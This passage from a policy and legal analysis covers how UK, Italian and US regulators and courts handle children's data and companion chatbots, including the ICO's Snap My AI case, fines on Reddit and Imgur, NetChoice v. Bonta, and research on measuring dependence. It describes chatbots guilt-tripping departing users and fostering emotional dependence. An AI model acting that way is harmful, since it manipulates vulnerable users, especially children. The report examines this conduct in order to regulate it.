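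The words "protected and supported" are broad enough to include protection from emotional pressure, but the duty itself is narrower. It applies when a company decides which technical and organizational measures it needs to meet its data protection obligations. It is also a process rule, in the terms used earlier, because it only requires the company to take children's needs into account. A company could consider a lonely child's needs carefully and still keep the plea. The ICO's *What should our general approach be to handling children's personal information?* adds that companies must be able to show that they considered children's needs, and that those already conforming to the code are likely to comply.

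Much of that demonstration would be in the DPIA, which the same guidance requires of any company planning to offer online services directly to children. Under Standard 5, the assessment should cover the intended and unintended consequences of using children's data to support engagement features. The ICO has already examined a DPIA for a chatbot, in its investigation of Snap's My AI.

The Act also gave the ICO better ways to find out what a company does with conversations. The explanatory notes to the *Data (Use And Access) Act 2025* describe powers to require a report from an approved expert at the company's expense and to summon people for interview. An expert with access to the system could run the comparison of goodbyes after different conversation histories, which outsiders can do only by building up those histories themselves. The Act also requires the Commissioner to have regard both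 to children's need for specific protection and to the desirability of promoting innovation and competition, which chatbot companies will probably cite.

### The unrevised code

The code still refers to the law as it stood in November 2019. On 15 May 2026 the ICO updated its general guidance on children's data to reflect the new Act, but the law firm A&O Shearman's *ICO updates guidance on using children's information* reported that revisions to the code would come later.

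Amending the code will also take more work than before. Under the 2025 Act, the ICO must publish a draft of any amendment and put it to a panel that includes experts and people the code is likely to affect, or their representatives. It must also publish an impact assessment and give reasons if it rejects the panel's recommendations. A panel on a chatbot revision could supply the knowledge of child development that the ICO admitted it lacked, and could also include the chatbot companies' trade associations.

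The separate code on AI may address chatbots sooner. Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force* reports that this code must include guidance on children's data. It will have the same legal effect as the children's code.

The government has also been considering broader rules. Its consultation on children's lives online ran from 2 March to 26 May 2026, according to the ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's consultation* (2026), and asked whether to restrict "addiction" and compulsive design. The ICO limited its response to data protection, supporting an "evidence-based approach" but taking no position on whether the wider changes should go ahead. It repeated the precautionary reading of Standard 5 and said that many persuasive features depend on behavioral tracking, real-time inference and personalization. This fits a chatbot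 that adapts to a child's mood, but the response discusses the recommendation systems of social media and video platforms and doesn't mention chatbots.

The ICO also acknowledged that a standard is hard to enforce when companies dispute its factual basis. It reported that some platforms still contest its view of the harm that their use of children's data may cause. It asked for faster appeals, and advised the government to expect "robust challenge" and to set clear statutory expectations without waiting for full consensus on the evidence.

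## How the children's code has been audited and enforced

Since September 2021, when the ICO began to expect services to meet the children's code, it has fined TikTok, Reddit and the owner of Imgur, in each case largely for using the data of children under 13 without a lawful basis. None of the fines was for a design that keeps children online. The ICO also investigated Snap's chatbot, My AI, and closed the case after Snap rewrote its risk assessment.

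### The ICO's tools, from audits to fines

The ICO's least coercive tool is an audit by consent, in which its staff examine how a company handles data and recommend improvements. A company can decline, although the ICO can also impose an audit. An information notice compels a company to hand over documents or answer questions. The company can appeal, but the ICO can fine it for ignoring the notice.

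The ICO often wants to see a company's DPIA. The GDPR requires a company to write one before using personal data in a way that is likely to pose a high risk, and to consult the ICO if the risk stays high despite planned safeguards. But the company doesn't have to file the DPIA with anyone, so the ICO normally sees it only on request.

If the ICO concludes that a company broke the law, it can issue a reprimand, which is a formal rebuke without a fine, an enforcement notice ordering the company to do or stop doing something, or a fine. It can send a preliminary enforcement notice and consider the company's reply before issuing the final one. Before a fine, it sends a notice of intent so that the company can respond. Companies can appeal final enforcement notices and fines to a tribunal. For a manipulative chatbot, the enforcement notice would probably matter most, because the ICO can use it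 to specify what has to change.

Much of the ICO's work on the code has not involved these formal steps. The *Children's Code Strategy progress update* (2024) reports that the ICO had applied "regulatory scrutiny" to 55 organizations by April 2024. That phrase could cover anything from a letter to an investigation.

### What an auditor would check

The ICO publishes an audit toolkit for the code. Each entry gives a control measure (what an auditor hopes to find), the risk if it is missing, ways to meet the ICO's expectations, and some optional extras. The toolkit page *Detrimental use of children's information*, which covers the subject of Standard 5, has an entry on engagement.

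The control measure requires that strategies for keeping people playing, watching "or otherwise staying online" do not harm a child's mental or physical wellbeing. The stated risk is that a service will affect a child's wellbeing by using "information driven methods" to encourage continued use. That could breach the GDPR's rules on fairness, using data only for its stated purpose, having a lawful basis and telling people how a company uses their data.

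The control measure is an outcome rule, and it is broader than Standard 5 because it doesn't mention personal data, although the risk beneath it does. It is also stricter than the entries beside it, which rule out marketing and personalized content only if they are "obviously" detrimental. The engagement entry has no such qualifier. One expectation is an outright ban: "Do not use personal information to incentivise continued use of the service." Standard 5 likewise tells services to avoid using children's data to reward them for staying. But the toolkit is only ordinary guidance, and the ICO is reviewing it because of the 2025 Act.

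The toolkit sets out what a service should do but does not specify what evidence an auditor should collect. The second column below lists evidence an auditor could reasonably request.

| Toolkit item | Evidence to request | Settings or judgment? |
|---|---|---|
| Let children pause without losing progress | A child's test account | Settings |
| Show prompts to take breaks (optional) | A child's test account | Settings |
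| Avoid penalties for disconnecting (optional) | Repeated exits from a test account | Mostly settings |
| Restrict unhealthy notifications, such as overnight ones (optional) | Notification settings and sending logs | Settings for the hours, judgment for the content |
| Provide age-appropriate content about breaks | The text shown to each age group | Settings show that it exists, judgment whether it suits the age |
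| Use no personal information to encourage continued use | Records of data flows and product experiments | Judgment, based on internal records |
| Let children leave without feeling pressured or disadvantaged | Exit screens and research with children | Judgment |
| Restrict or remove addictive elements | A list of features, with usage data by age | Judgment |
| Review the service regularly for addictive capabilities (optional) | Dated reviews and the changes that followed | Records show that it happened, judgment whether it was any good |
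| Monitor and support children who engage excessively (optional) | Thresholds, alerts and follow-up records | Judgment |

On a companion chatbot, the items that are easy to check are the least useful. Nearly every chatbot would pass the item on pausing, because a child can leave a chat at any moment and return the next day. Whether the child feels pressured depends on what the chatbot writes, which can't be checked from a settings page. Under the last item, a company has to monitor children to notice excessive use, which means collecting more data about the people the code protects.

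### Snap's My AI

My AI is a chatbot inside the messaging app Snapchat, built on OpenAI's technology. Snap launched it for paying subscribers on 27 February 2023 and opened it to all UK users on 19 April. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), the fullest account of the case, reports that about 35.5% of My AI's average daily UK users in the weeks before the wider release were aged 13 to 17. It also refers to Snap's intention for My AI to operate as an "AI best friend".

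The ICO met Snap the day after the wider release and then asked informally for the DPIA. Snap replied that it was "not minded to share it at this stage". The ICO sent an information notice on 19 May and by 5 June had four unredacted versions, the earliest dated three days before the launch. The ICO opened a formal investigation later that month.

On 6 October 2023 the ICO issued Snap a preliminary enforcement notice over its chatbot, My AI. A final notice on the same terms would have barred Snap from using UK users' data for My AI until it produced an assessment the ICO accepted. The Independent quoted the Commissioner, John Edwards, on a "worrying failure" to identify and assess the privacy risks to children. It also quoted a Snap spokeswoman, who said the chatbot had gone through a robust legal and privacy review.

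The ICO alleged that Snap's DPIA fell short on every element listed in Article 35 of the GDPR. In its provisional view, Snap had not properly described how it would use the data, considered whether that use was necessary and proportionate, assessed the risks to users, or identified measures to reduce them. In the first two versions, Snap recorded that the risks would be "compounded" for users aged 13 to 17 but listed no extra protection for them. The ICO also alleged that Snap should have consulted it before the launch, because Snap had rated the remaining risk to teenagers as high in all four versions.

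Snap sent a fifth version on 22 November. It set out step by step what data went to OpenAI and to Microsoft, which supplied the advertising, and how long Snap kept it. Snap rated seven risks for likelihood and severity, explained why it had rejected alternative safeguards, and went through the code's 15 standards one by one for teenage users. It also explained that the "high" rating should have been "medium", an error nobody had noticed in four successive documents. A senior executive confirmed this in a witness statement. The ICO accepted the explanation but noted that Snap had described the same process as "careful, thorough and rigorous".

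In December 2023 Snap revised the notice that users see when they first open My AI, restoring a warning against sharing sensitive information. It later let parents turn the chatbot off on a teenager's account. On 21 May 2024 the ICO decided that the fifth DPIA met the requirements of the law, which left no grounds for an enforcement notice. In *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), the ICO also warned the industry to address data protection risks before bringing generative AI to market.

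One of the seven risks Snap identified was that teenagers might place "excessive reliance" on My AI for emotional support, which could lead to isolation or loneliness. A process rule had therefore led a company to put the risk of emotional dependence in writing. It is less clear what Snap did about it. The decision lists four measures specifically for teenagers: replies adjusted to the user's age range, a notice suggesting that they ask an adult when unsure of an answer, information and controls for parents, and limits on using the chatbot for homework. None of these specifically addressed emotional reliance, although a worried parent could turn the chatbot off.

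The case depended on Snap's written assessment because Article 35 imposes a duty to assess. The decision quotes a High Court test under which a company must exercise reasonable judgment after reasonable inquiry, and fails if its approach is demonstrably false or clearly lacking. A company can pass that test even if the regulator doubts its conclusion. Snap, for example, concluded that users would if anything be "more tentative" about sharing personal information with My AI than with a traditional search service. The ICO did not decide whether this was right or whether Snap's wider use of data for My AI was lawful. The decision cites Snap's log of problems with My AI's replies from April to June 2023 only as evidence that the chatbot handled sensitive data.

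The ICO would have needed a different case, probably one about fairness, to judge the chatbot's replies. Its choice is understandable, because it could compare a document with a statutory list within months, whereas hardly anyone in 2023 had evidence about how chatbots affect teenagers' loneliness. But a company that had written the fifth DPIA before launch could have released the same chatbot, with the same replies, and faced no complaint under Article 35.

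### TikTok, Reddit and Imgur

In March 2025 the ICO announced investigations of three platforms. Two concerned how the discussion site Reddit and the image-sharing site Imgur establish users' ages. The third concerned how TikTok uses the data of 13- to 17-year-olds to recommend content to them, according to the ICO's *Investigations announced into how social media and video sharing platforms use UK* (2025).

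The Imgur case ended first. Its owner, MediaLab, allowed children under 13 to use the site if a parent supervised them, but it had no way of knowing users' ages and so couldn't ensure that a parent had consented, as the ICO's *MediaLab.AI, Inc* (2026) explains. In its penalty notice, the ICO (2026) also found that MediaLab had breached its duty to carry out a DPIA. The ICO told MediaLab on 10 September 2025 that it intended to fine it. By the end of that month Imgur was no longer available in the UK, which the ICO's *Statement* (2025) called a "commercial decision", so British children lost access to the site rather than getting a safer version. In February 2026 the ICO set the fine at £247,590, having considered MediaLab's acceptance of the findings and its promise to fix the problems if Imgur returns, according to the ICO's *Imgur owner MediaLab fined over children's privacy failures* (2026).

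Reddit's fine, announced later the same month, was £14.47 million. Reddit's terms barred children under 13, but the company had no measures to check ages until July 2025. It allowed teenagers to use the platform throughout, but had not carried out a DPIA on the risks to children before January 2025, according to the ICO's *Reddit issued with £14.47m fine for children's privacy failures* (2026). Reddit appealed, but withdrew the appeal in December 2026, three months before the hearing. Wraight (2026) reports in *ICO's £14.47m fine on Reddit becomes final as appeal is withdrawn* that the fine is now final. Reddit still disagrees with the decision, according to its statement in Smalley (2026), *Reddit agrees to nearly $19 million fine*.

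TikTok's fine is older and arguably has nothing to do with the code. The ICO fined the company £12.7 million in April 2023, but the penalty notice covers May 2018 to July 2020, which ended before the code took effect. Both sides accepted before the Upper Tribunal that children under 13 had got past TikTok's age check by entering a false date of birth. TikTok argued that the ICO had no power to impose the fine, because the law gives special protection to data used for purposes such as journalism and art. Monckton Chambers' *Information Commissioner secures significant victory against TikTok* (2026) reported in August that the tribunal had rejected this argument. TikTok dropped its appeal the next month, more than six years after the conduct ended.

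The newer TikTok investigation comes closest to addressing prolonged use. Edwards said at its launch that the ICO would look at whether TikTok's practices could lead to children spending "more time than is healthy" on the platform, according to the BBC's *TikTok investigated over use of children's data*. A year later, the ICO's *Open letter issued to tech firms to strengthen age checks* (2026) mentioned the investigation without giving an outcome. In the letter, the ICO also expressed concern about recommendations that increase "the risk of addiction to platforms", and said it had asked Meta in December 2025 for information about Instagram's recommendations.

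Part of the delay may come from a dispute over evidence. TikTok appealed against a notice demanding information about its recommendations to teenagers, and apparently dropped the appeal only in September 2026, eighteen months after the announcement, according to The News International's *TikTok drops appeal, agrees to pay £12.7m child data fine* (2026).

No fine or enforcement notice under UK data protection law appears to have been based on design that prolongs engagement. The breaches that led to fines were much easier to prove. The ICO could learn from the sign-up process that Reddit had no age check, and from the company's files that it had no DPIA about children. To show that recommendations are unfair because they keep children watching, the ICO would need the company's own viewing data and would have to overcome the company's objections to the evidence of harm. EU regulators have pursued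 addictive design under the Digital Services Act, which isn't limited to personal data.

### Italy's case against Replika

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against a companion chatbot sooner and without a design code. In February 2023 it issued an emergency order requiring Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop using the data of people in Italy. The Garante cited the risks to children and emotionally fragile people from an app meant to influence its users' mood.

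In 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million. It found that the company had not identified a legal basis for its use of data by the time of the order, that its privacy policy was inadequate, and that it had no age check although it claimed to exclude minors. The Garante opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained the underlying model.

Concern about emotional harm prompted the Italian Garante's order against Luka, but the fine was for breaches much like those of Reddit and MediaLab. The Garante's emergency powers under the GDPR sped up its response more than a code would have. A code might still have helped afterwards by giving Luka something more specific to fix than its paperwork and age check. Neither the Garante nor the ICO has decided when a chatbot's efforts to hold a user's attention become unfair.

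### Whether services changed

The ICO's best evidence comes from its review of 34 social media and video platforms between March and May 2024. It chose them mainly by UK downloads, Ofcom's research on what children use, and whether their terms allow under-18s. Reviewers opened accounts as if they were children of different ages and recorded the default settings and privacy information. They completed the full set of observations on only 30 platforms, and they did not try to simulate how a real child behaves after signing up.

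Most platforms set children's profiles to private by default, as the code requires. The ICO wrote to five platforms about weaknesses in their default privacy settings, giving them eight weeks to change or justify their approach. It also wrote to four about location sharing and to four about age checks. By March 2025, five platforms had strengthened their default privacy settings, four had restricted location sharing and two had limited targeted advertising to children, according to *ICO launches investigation into how social platforms use children's personal data* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

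The numbers are modest, but they are fairly good evidence that the code works for settings. The ICO named particular faults, and changes in the same areas followed within months. It had much less success with recommender systems. The 2024 update named sleep disruption, poor attention and addiction as possible results of using children's data to promote "sustained viewing", but the reviewers could learn little from privacy notices about how the systems work. The ICO responded with a call for evidence and further talks with the platforms.

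The call drew 20 responses, 11 of which discussed recommendations. Several respondents described endless scrolling and autoplay as addictive, and one compared likes and shares to a slot machine (ICO, 2025). The ICO had asked for examples of good practice, but nobody offered a specific one. Only one respondent, a trade association, reported that the code had benefited its sector, including through clearer information about data use. The association also reported spending on risk assessments and new policies, and more customer complaints about age gates.

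The best-known independent count, *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* (2024), lists 128 changes to children's safety and privacy that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap announced between 2017 and 2024. It was written by Steve Wood, a former deputy commissioner at the ICO, and published by a research center that 5Rights runs with the London School of Economics. The largest number in any year, 42, came in 2021, when the ICO began to expect companies to conform to the code.

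The timing suggests that the code had an effect, but a count like this relies on what companies chose to announce, and it gives a minor new control the same weight as a major change of defaults. It also cannot separate the code's effect from that of other pressures on the same companies, such as the GDPR, new online safety laws and bad publicity in the United States. Reddit, for example, introduced age verification for mature content in July 2025. That month, Reddit received the ICO's provisional findings, and the Online Safety Act's duties to protect children took effect, with Ofcom enforcing them.

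A better test would compare the same service in the UK and in a country without such a code, before and after September 2021. It would still miss the code's effect if companies changed their products worldwide, as the code's supporters hope.

### Complaints that enforcement was slow

5Rights, whose founder proposed the code in Parliament, has been one of the ICO's more persistent critics. According to its *TikTok, Reddit and Imgur investigated for UK Age Appropriate Design Code breach*, 5Rights complained in 2024 of repeated breaches of children's data protection and called for robust enforcement and more openness. It welcomed the three investigations as a step in that direction, as well as the ICO's decision to finally name the companies.

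5Rights' *UK Information Commissioner issues first financial penalty under the Children's Code* treats the Imgur fine as the first under the code, although the ICO fined Imgur's owner, MediaLab, under the GDPR. The fine came almost four and a half years after the ICO began to expect services to conform to the code. Others who answered the call for evidence complained that the ICO had taken no substantive action against adult sites that many children visit, or wanted it to explain how AI companies should apply the code.

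The ICO replied that it had put social media and video platforms first because many children use them and they could pose risks, and that the code still applies to the other services it covers. In its 2024 update, the ICO described options ranging from advice to formal action, and predicted more "focused engagement" alongside investigations.

The ICO's quiet engagement with companies has some merit. Letters about default settings brought results faster than any of the fines, and the TikTok litigation shows how long a determined company can hold out. But 5Rights seems to be right about openness, at least. Quiet engagement is hard for outsiders to judge because they can't tell which companies the ICO approached, what it asked for or how many refused.

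Delay is also a bigger problem with chatbots than with default settings, because a chatbot can change completely while a case is open. Snapchat's My AI had been available for almost 15 months when the ICO closed its investigation, and the assessment the ICO approved was six months old.

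## Free speech challenges to American design codes

In 2022 California's legislature unanimously passed the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which closely follows the UK children's code. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Guts California's Kids Code Once Again* (2026), a hostile account, says that a British baroness drafted and pushed for the bill. She was Baroness Kidron, who had proposed the UK code in the House of Lords.

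California made its standards binding, whereas the ICO can only punish a breach of the law behind its code. The state's Attorney General can sue a business that violates a standard and seek up to $2,500 per affected child if the violation is negligent, or $7,500 if it is intentional. A negligent violation affecting a million children could therefore bring a penalty of up to $2.5 billion.

The act also went further than the UK code on prolonged use. A company's impact assessment had to cover whether the service used design features to "increase, sustain, or extend use", whereas the ICO had deleted "extend use" from its own standard on nudges. California's ban on dark patterns, which are interfaces that undermine a user's ability to choose, also extended beyond privacy to steering a child into any action the business had reason to know was "materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being.

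### NetChoice v. Bonta

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued in December 2022, before the act took effect. It argued mainly that the act violated the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict or compel speech, and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that suspends a law while the case continues. To get one, a challenger must show, among other things, that it is likely to win.

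The federal district court blocked the whole act on 18 September 2023. On 16 August 2024, the Ninth Circuit appeals court kept the injunction only for the impact assessments and the provisions tied to them. The district court blocked the whole act again on 13 March 2025, and the Ninth Circuit narrowed that injunction a year later. The second appeal ruling took effect on 3 April 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *Injunction on California AADC Partially Vacated* (2026).

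| UK standard | California's version | Status since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2. DPIAs | Assess eight kinds of risk before launch and plan to reduce them | Blocked as compelled speech |
| 3. Age appropriate application | Estimate children's ages or give everyone a child's protections | In force, challenge continues |
| 5. Detrimental use of data | No use of a child's data that the business has reason to know is "materially detrimental" | Blocked as vague |
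| 6. Policies and community standards | Enforce published policies | In force, according to Wiley |
| 7. Default settings | High privacy, absent a compelling reason | In force |
| 10. Geolocation | No collection of precise location by default unless strictly necessary | In force |
| 12. Profiling | Off by default, with exceptions | Blocked as vague |
| 13. Nudge techniques | No dark patterns that cost children data, privacy or well-being | Blocked as vague |

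The entry on published policies matters for chatbots because it would let the state act when a company breaks its promises. This entry is also less certain than the others. The district court blocked that duty in 2025 and California didn't appeal on it, so the Ninth Circuit treated it as outside the case. But the Ninth Circuit then lifted everything in the injunction except the parts on data use and dark patterns.

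Both sides claimed success. NetChoice counts five of the six provisions it challenged as still blocked and describes the sixth as "hanging by a thread". Its count excludes the provisions that were not part of the appeal, many of which are now in force. But the provisions that most directly protect a child's wellbeing are all blocked. There is no final judgment yet, and the case has gone back to the district court.

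### Compelled opinions about harm

The 2024 ruling in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* concerned the impact assessments that California required companies to write. Most of the eight questions asked whether children might encounter harmful content, contacts or conduct, and companies then had to produce a timed plan to reduce the risks. Judge Milan Smith, writing for the court, concluded that this forced companies to give opinions on controversial subjects and turned them into censors for the state.

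California gave the example of a pupil who researches eating disorders for a school project and then gets recommendations for more material on the subject. As Smith pointed out, a company can't assess the risk in those recommendations without first deciding which material about eating disorders is harmful. Keeping the assessments confidential made no difference, since the First Amendment can protect a company from having to state an opinion even to the government.

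The court therefore applied strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that it is pursuing a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. California probably couldn't show this, because it could instead have encouraged content filters, educated parents and children, or relied on existing criminal law.

Free speech challenges are a serious obstacle to copying the UK code's process rules in the United States. The ICO's investigation led Snap to write that teenagers might rely excessively on My AI for emotional support. If a US state demanded a similar statement, the company could object that the state was forcing it to express an opinion about harm.

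However, Smith wrote in the ruling that a duty to measure and disclose certain risks might be acceptable, and expressly left open whether a state could require a narrower report on features that extend use. A state could ask a chatbot company how long children's sessions last, or how often the chatbot sends another message after a child says goodbye. The company could report these facts without saying whether they are bad for children.

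### Coverage based on content

In 2025 the district court accepted a broader objection, that the entire act was a content-based regulation of speech and therefore subject to strict scrutiny. The act applies to services that children are likely to use, and content such as games or cartoons is one sign of such a service. The court reasoned that a company would have to examine its content to find out whether the act applied.

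The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026). Judge Smith read the act as listing six separate tests, any one of which is enough for the act to apply. On this reading, the act covers a company whose own figures show that many children use its service, whatever the service contains. Payment apps and ride-hailing services could therefore be covered.

NetChoice had also brought a facial challenge, which attacks a law as a whole instead of its application to a particular company. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court required such challengers to examine all of a law's applications and show that the unconstitutional ones substantially outweigh the rest. NetChoice fell short because it had concentrated on companies that publish content. Its challenge to age estimation failed for a similar reason, and the court hearing its case noted that a company can avoid estimating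 ages by giving everyone a child's protections. NetChoice could still win on either point with better evidence.

A law on companion chatbots might be more exposed to this objection than California's act. Smith noted that several district courts had treated laws as content-based because they singled out services for social interaction and left out those for news or shopping. A definition that covers chatbots offering emotional conversation, but not those offering tax advice, is open to the same argument. Covering every chatbot that many children use would be legally safer, and it would also include a homework assistant that a child confides in.

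### Vagueness in "materially detrimental"

The US Constitution requires a law to give people fair notice of what it forbids, and courts apply that requirement more strictly when speech is involved. A vague law also lets officials choose whom to punish.

California argued that "materially detrimental" has a plain meaning, giving examples such as using a child's data to connect the child with an abuser or to recommend tobacco. Smith replied that these were extreme cases and that the difficult ones were "sleep loss, distraction, or hurt feelings". The act did not specify which of these counted. It also referred to the well-being of "a child", so a company with millions of young users might be liable because one of them reacted badly.

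The "best interests of children" standard failed too. California borrowed the phrase from family law, where a judge applies it to one child after hearing the facts. A company would have to decide in advance what was best for every child who might use its service. Some of the prohibitions applied only if the company had "reason to know" of the harm, but that didn't help because the company still couldn't tell which kinds of harm counted.

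Oddly, the act's duty to set high privacy defaults, which has an exception based on children's best interests, remains in force after the ruling because it wasn't part of the appeal.

### Why vague standards can work in the UK

Standard 5 of the ICO's code in the UK and California's ban on detrimental uses of data are similar in substance. Standard 5 survives partly because nobody can be fined for departing from it, and partly because outside sources, such as the Chief Medical Officers' advice, give it some of the detail that California's act lacked.

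California penalized companies for violating the vague terms themselves. The legislature softened this by giving companies that had substantially complied with the impact assessment requirements 90 days to correct a violation before the state could sue. Because this grace period depended on the assessments, the Ninth Circuit blocked both in 2024, so NetChoice's victory made the rest of the act harsher.

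NetChoice could challenge the wording of California's law before the state had enforced it against anyone, so the court had to imagine how officials might apply it. UK courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament for vagueness, and disputes about the UK code will usually arise over a particular company's conduct, so the court will have facts to consider.

The contrast has limits, because the GDPR's fairness principle, which does carry fines, is hardly more precise than "materially detrimental". The UK arrangement moves the vagueness from the code to the underlying duty, so a company fined there for keeping children online too long would presumably also complain about unclear standards.

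### How other states have redrafted

In February 2026, South Carolina became the fifth state to enact a design code law, after California, Maryland, Nebraska and Vermont, according to Wilson Sonsini's *South Carolina Becomes Fifth State to Enact Age-Appropriate Design Code*. JD Supra's *South Carolina's New Age-Appropriate Code Design Act Signed into Law* reports that Maryland's law remains in effect while NetChoice's challenge proceeds to discovery (the exchange of evidence).

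The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, argues in *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* that California could easily fix the vagueness problem by deleting the vague terms and keeping its limits on data use and manipulation. The laws in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina already omit those terms, so EPIC thinks NetChoice can't easily use the 2026 ruling against them.

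South Carolina's design code requires services to take reasonable care to prevent defined harms, including "compulsive usage" and "severe emotional distress", according to Morrison Foerster's *The Youth Panic Playbook* (2026). The word "severe" should exclude mere hurt feelings. But Holland & Knight (2026) list "compulsive usage", "materially detrimental" and "well-being" among the terms that companies now attack as vague. A company would still need to know when a teenager's enthusiastic use of a chatbot becomes compulsive.

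The act also requires a public audit, which includes the service's age checks, its handling of requests about minors' data and a description of its algorithms, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *South Carolina's Age-Appropriate Code Design Act*. These items may be easier for the state to defend than California's questions about harmful content because they are closer to factual disclosure. But the penalties are severe. Services are liable for three times the damages they cause, and officers and employees can be personally liable for "willful and wanton" violations.

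NetChoice sued four days after the governor signed the act. NetChoice (2026) argues in its motion for an injunction that the act is vague and would force radical changes in what websites can publish. The motion was still pending in July 2026.

Court rulings on other laws about design and use have been mixed. In December 2025 a federal judge blocked an Arkansas ban on features that platforms know can have harmful effects, finding that it probably prohibited too much protected speech (Bloomberg Law, *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech*, 2025). The ban was based on outcomes, much like a rule against fostering dependence would be. Two months later another judge blocked Virginia's daily time limits for minors on social media (DLA Piper, *Virginia's Social Media Time-Limit Law for Minors Blocked*, 2026). Those limits were clear, so precision alone doesn't save a rule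 that restricts access to speech. Colorado's mandatory warning labels for young users were also subject to a 2025 injunction, which NetChoice (2026) cites in its challenge to a Minnesota law.

California has done better with a law that names a specific feature. Its Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act bars platforms from showing children algorithmic feeds without a parent's consent. Johnson (2026) reports in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* that the Ninth Circuit upheld the act in September 2025. Johnson, who wrote a brief supporting the state's design code, reads the two cases together as advice on drafting. On 5 August 2026, Judge Edward Davila denied Meta and TikTok a preliminary injunction (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports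 a judge's view that algorithms predicting what users will find interesting are not protected speech.

Appeals courts have also become more receptive to age-based limits on social media. They restored Ohio's restrictions in June 2026 (ABC News, *Court orders Ohio restrictions on kids' use of social media restored*, 2026) and rejected a challenge to Georgia's in October (Reason, *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law*, 2026). Those laws control who may use a service, so the rulings offer only indirect support for rules about how it behaves.

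### Whether a chatbot's words are speech

Unlike a feed, which selects posts that people wrote, a chatbot composes its own messages. The best-known ruling on whether those messages are speech came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother brought the case under product liability and other laws after her 14-year-old son, who had been talking to a Character.AI chatbot, killed himself.

The company asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the First Amendment protects "speech, not just human speakers", and that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words (Mintz, *AI Law Moratorium Faces Senate Hurdles*, 2025). Judge Anne Conway refused on 21 May 2025, writing that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech" and that she was "not prepared" to hold that they were.

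Judge Conway's ruling was narrower than some headlines suggested. She did not decide that chatbot output lacks protection, and *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, notes her qualifier "at this stage". She also let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, according to a news report published by the Free Speech Center. The parties later settled, so no appeals court ruled on the question in this case.

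FIRE, a free speech group, argued in a brief that the decision broke with a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. The argument has force because people choose to read what a chatbot writes, and a government that could freely control that text could forbid chatbots to criticize the government. But that doesn't mean the First Amendment protects everything a chatbot does to keep a user talking.

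Supporters of a dependence rule would say that it governs product design, since a chatbot that pleads with a departing user resembles a website that hides its cancel button. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit left open whether dark patterns are protected speech, and noted that design scholars count infinite scroll, autoplay and Snapchat's streaks among them. The comparison works well for a notification sent after two days of inactivity, because a state can regulate its timing without considering its content. It works less well for a plea such as "Who will you talk to when you can't sleep?", because the pressure comes from the meaning of the words, and a regulator has to read them to know whether the company broke the rule.

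A state might instead argue that such pleas are commercial speech, which gets less protection, and none if it is misleading. A chatbot's claim that it will be lonely without the user is arguably misleading. But courts mainly treat advertisements and offers of sale as commercial speech, so the label would fit a plea to renew a subscription much better than a plea to keep chatting.

### Drafting a dependence rule to survive

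A penalty for "fostering emotional dependence" would probably fail in the Ninth Circuit unless the law defined the term precisely. A company would have to predict how each child would respond, and the harm might begin with the lost sleep and hurt feelings that troubled the court. Requiring proof of severe harm would give companies better notice, but the state could not act until a child had suffered that harm.

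A behavior rule avoids most of the vagueness. For example, a state could require a chatbot to end the session when a child clearly asks to leave, and forbid the app to contact the child again that day unless the child has asked for a reminder. A company would know what to build, and the rule would apply equally to a guilt-trip, a tantalizing question and a cheerful joke. The rule would also block some harmless messages, and a court might count that against it if the court considers those messages speech. A ban on guilt-tripping alone would restrict less, but it would face a stricter First Amendment test because it would depend on the content of the message.

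## What experiments show about the causes of dependence

Experiments have identified chatbot replies that keep people chatting after they try to leave, and designs that make people more attached to a chatbot. No trial so far has shown that a particular chatbot behavior causes lasting emotional dependence. A code that names specific behaviors therefore has good evidence for rules meant to prevent prolonged chats or attachment, but little for rules meant to prevent lasting dependence.

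Debates about chatbots often conflate three claims. The first is that a chatbot's behavior prolongs a session, which researchers can test in an afternoon. The second is that heavy users tend to be lonelier, which a survey can show without establishing whether the loneliness or the heavy use came first. The third is that a design causes lasting dependence, which is much harder to test because researchers have to randomly assign people to different designs and follow them for months.

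### How researchers measure dependence

Researchers measure dependence with questionnaires, mostly adapted from work on dependence between people or on compulsive internet use. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, used four in a trial run by MIT and OpenAI. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, the companion paper, give their names:

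- ADS-9 measures emotional dependence, meaning distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it.
- PCUS, the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, asks about preoccupation, difficulty controlling use, and interference with tasks and sleep.
- ULS-8 measures loneliness.
- LSNS-6 measures contact with family and friends.

Neither of the first two scales alone establishes emotional dependence in the full sense, because someone can feel they need a chatbot and be no worse off for it. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) reports that critics of the problematic-use scale also object to treating intensive use as a disorder without clear evidence of lost control and harm.

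Small changes to a scale can matter too. In their version, Suh and colleagues left out the questions about two of the clearest signs of dependence, anxiety when the chatbot is unavailable and failed attempts to cut down, because another part of their survey covered similar ground. They also changed the scoring, so their results can't be compared with any published cutoff.

### Replies that delay a goodbye

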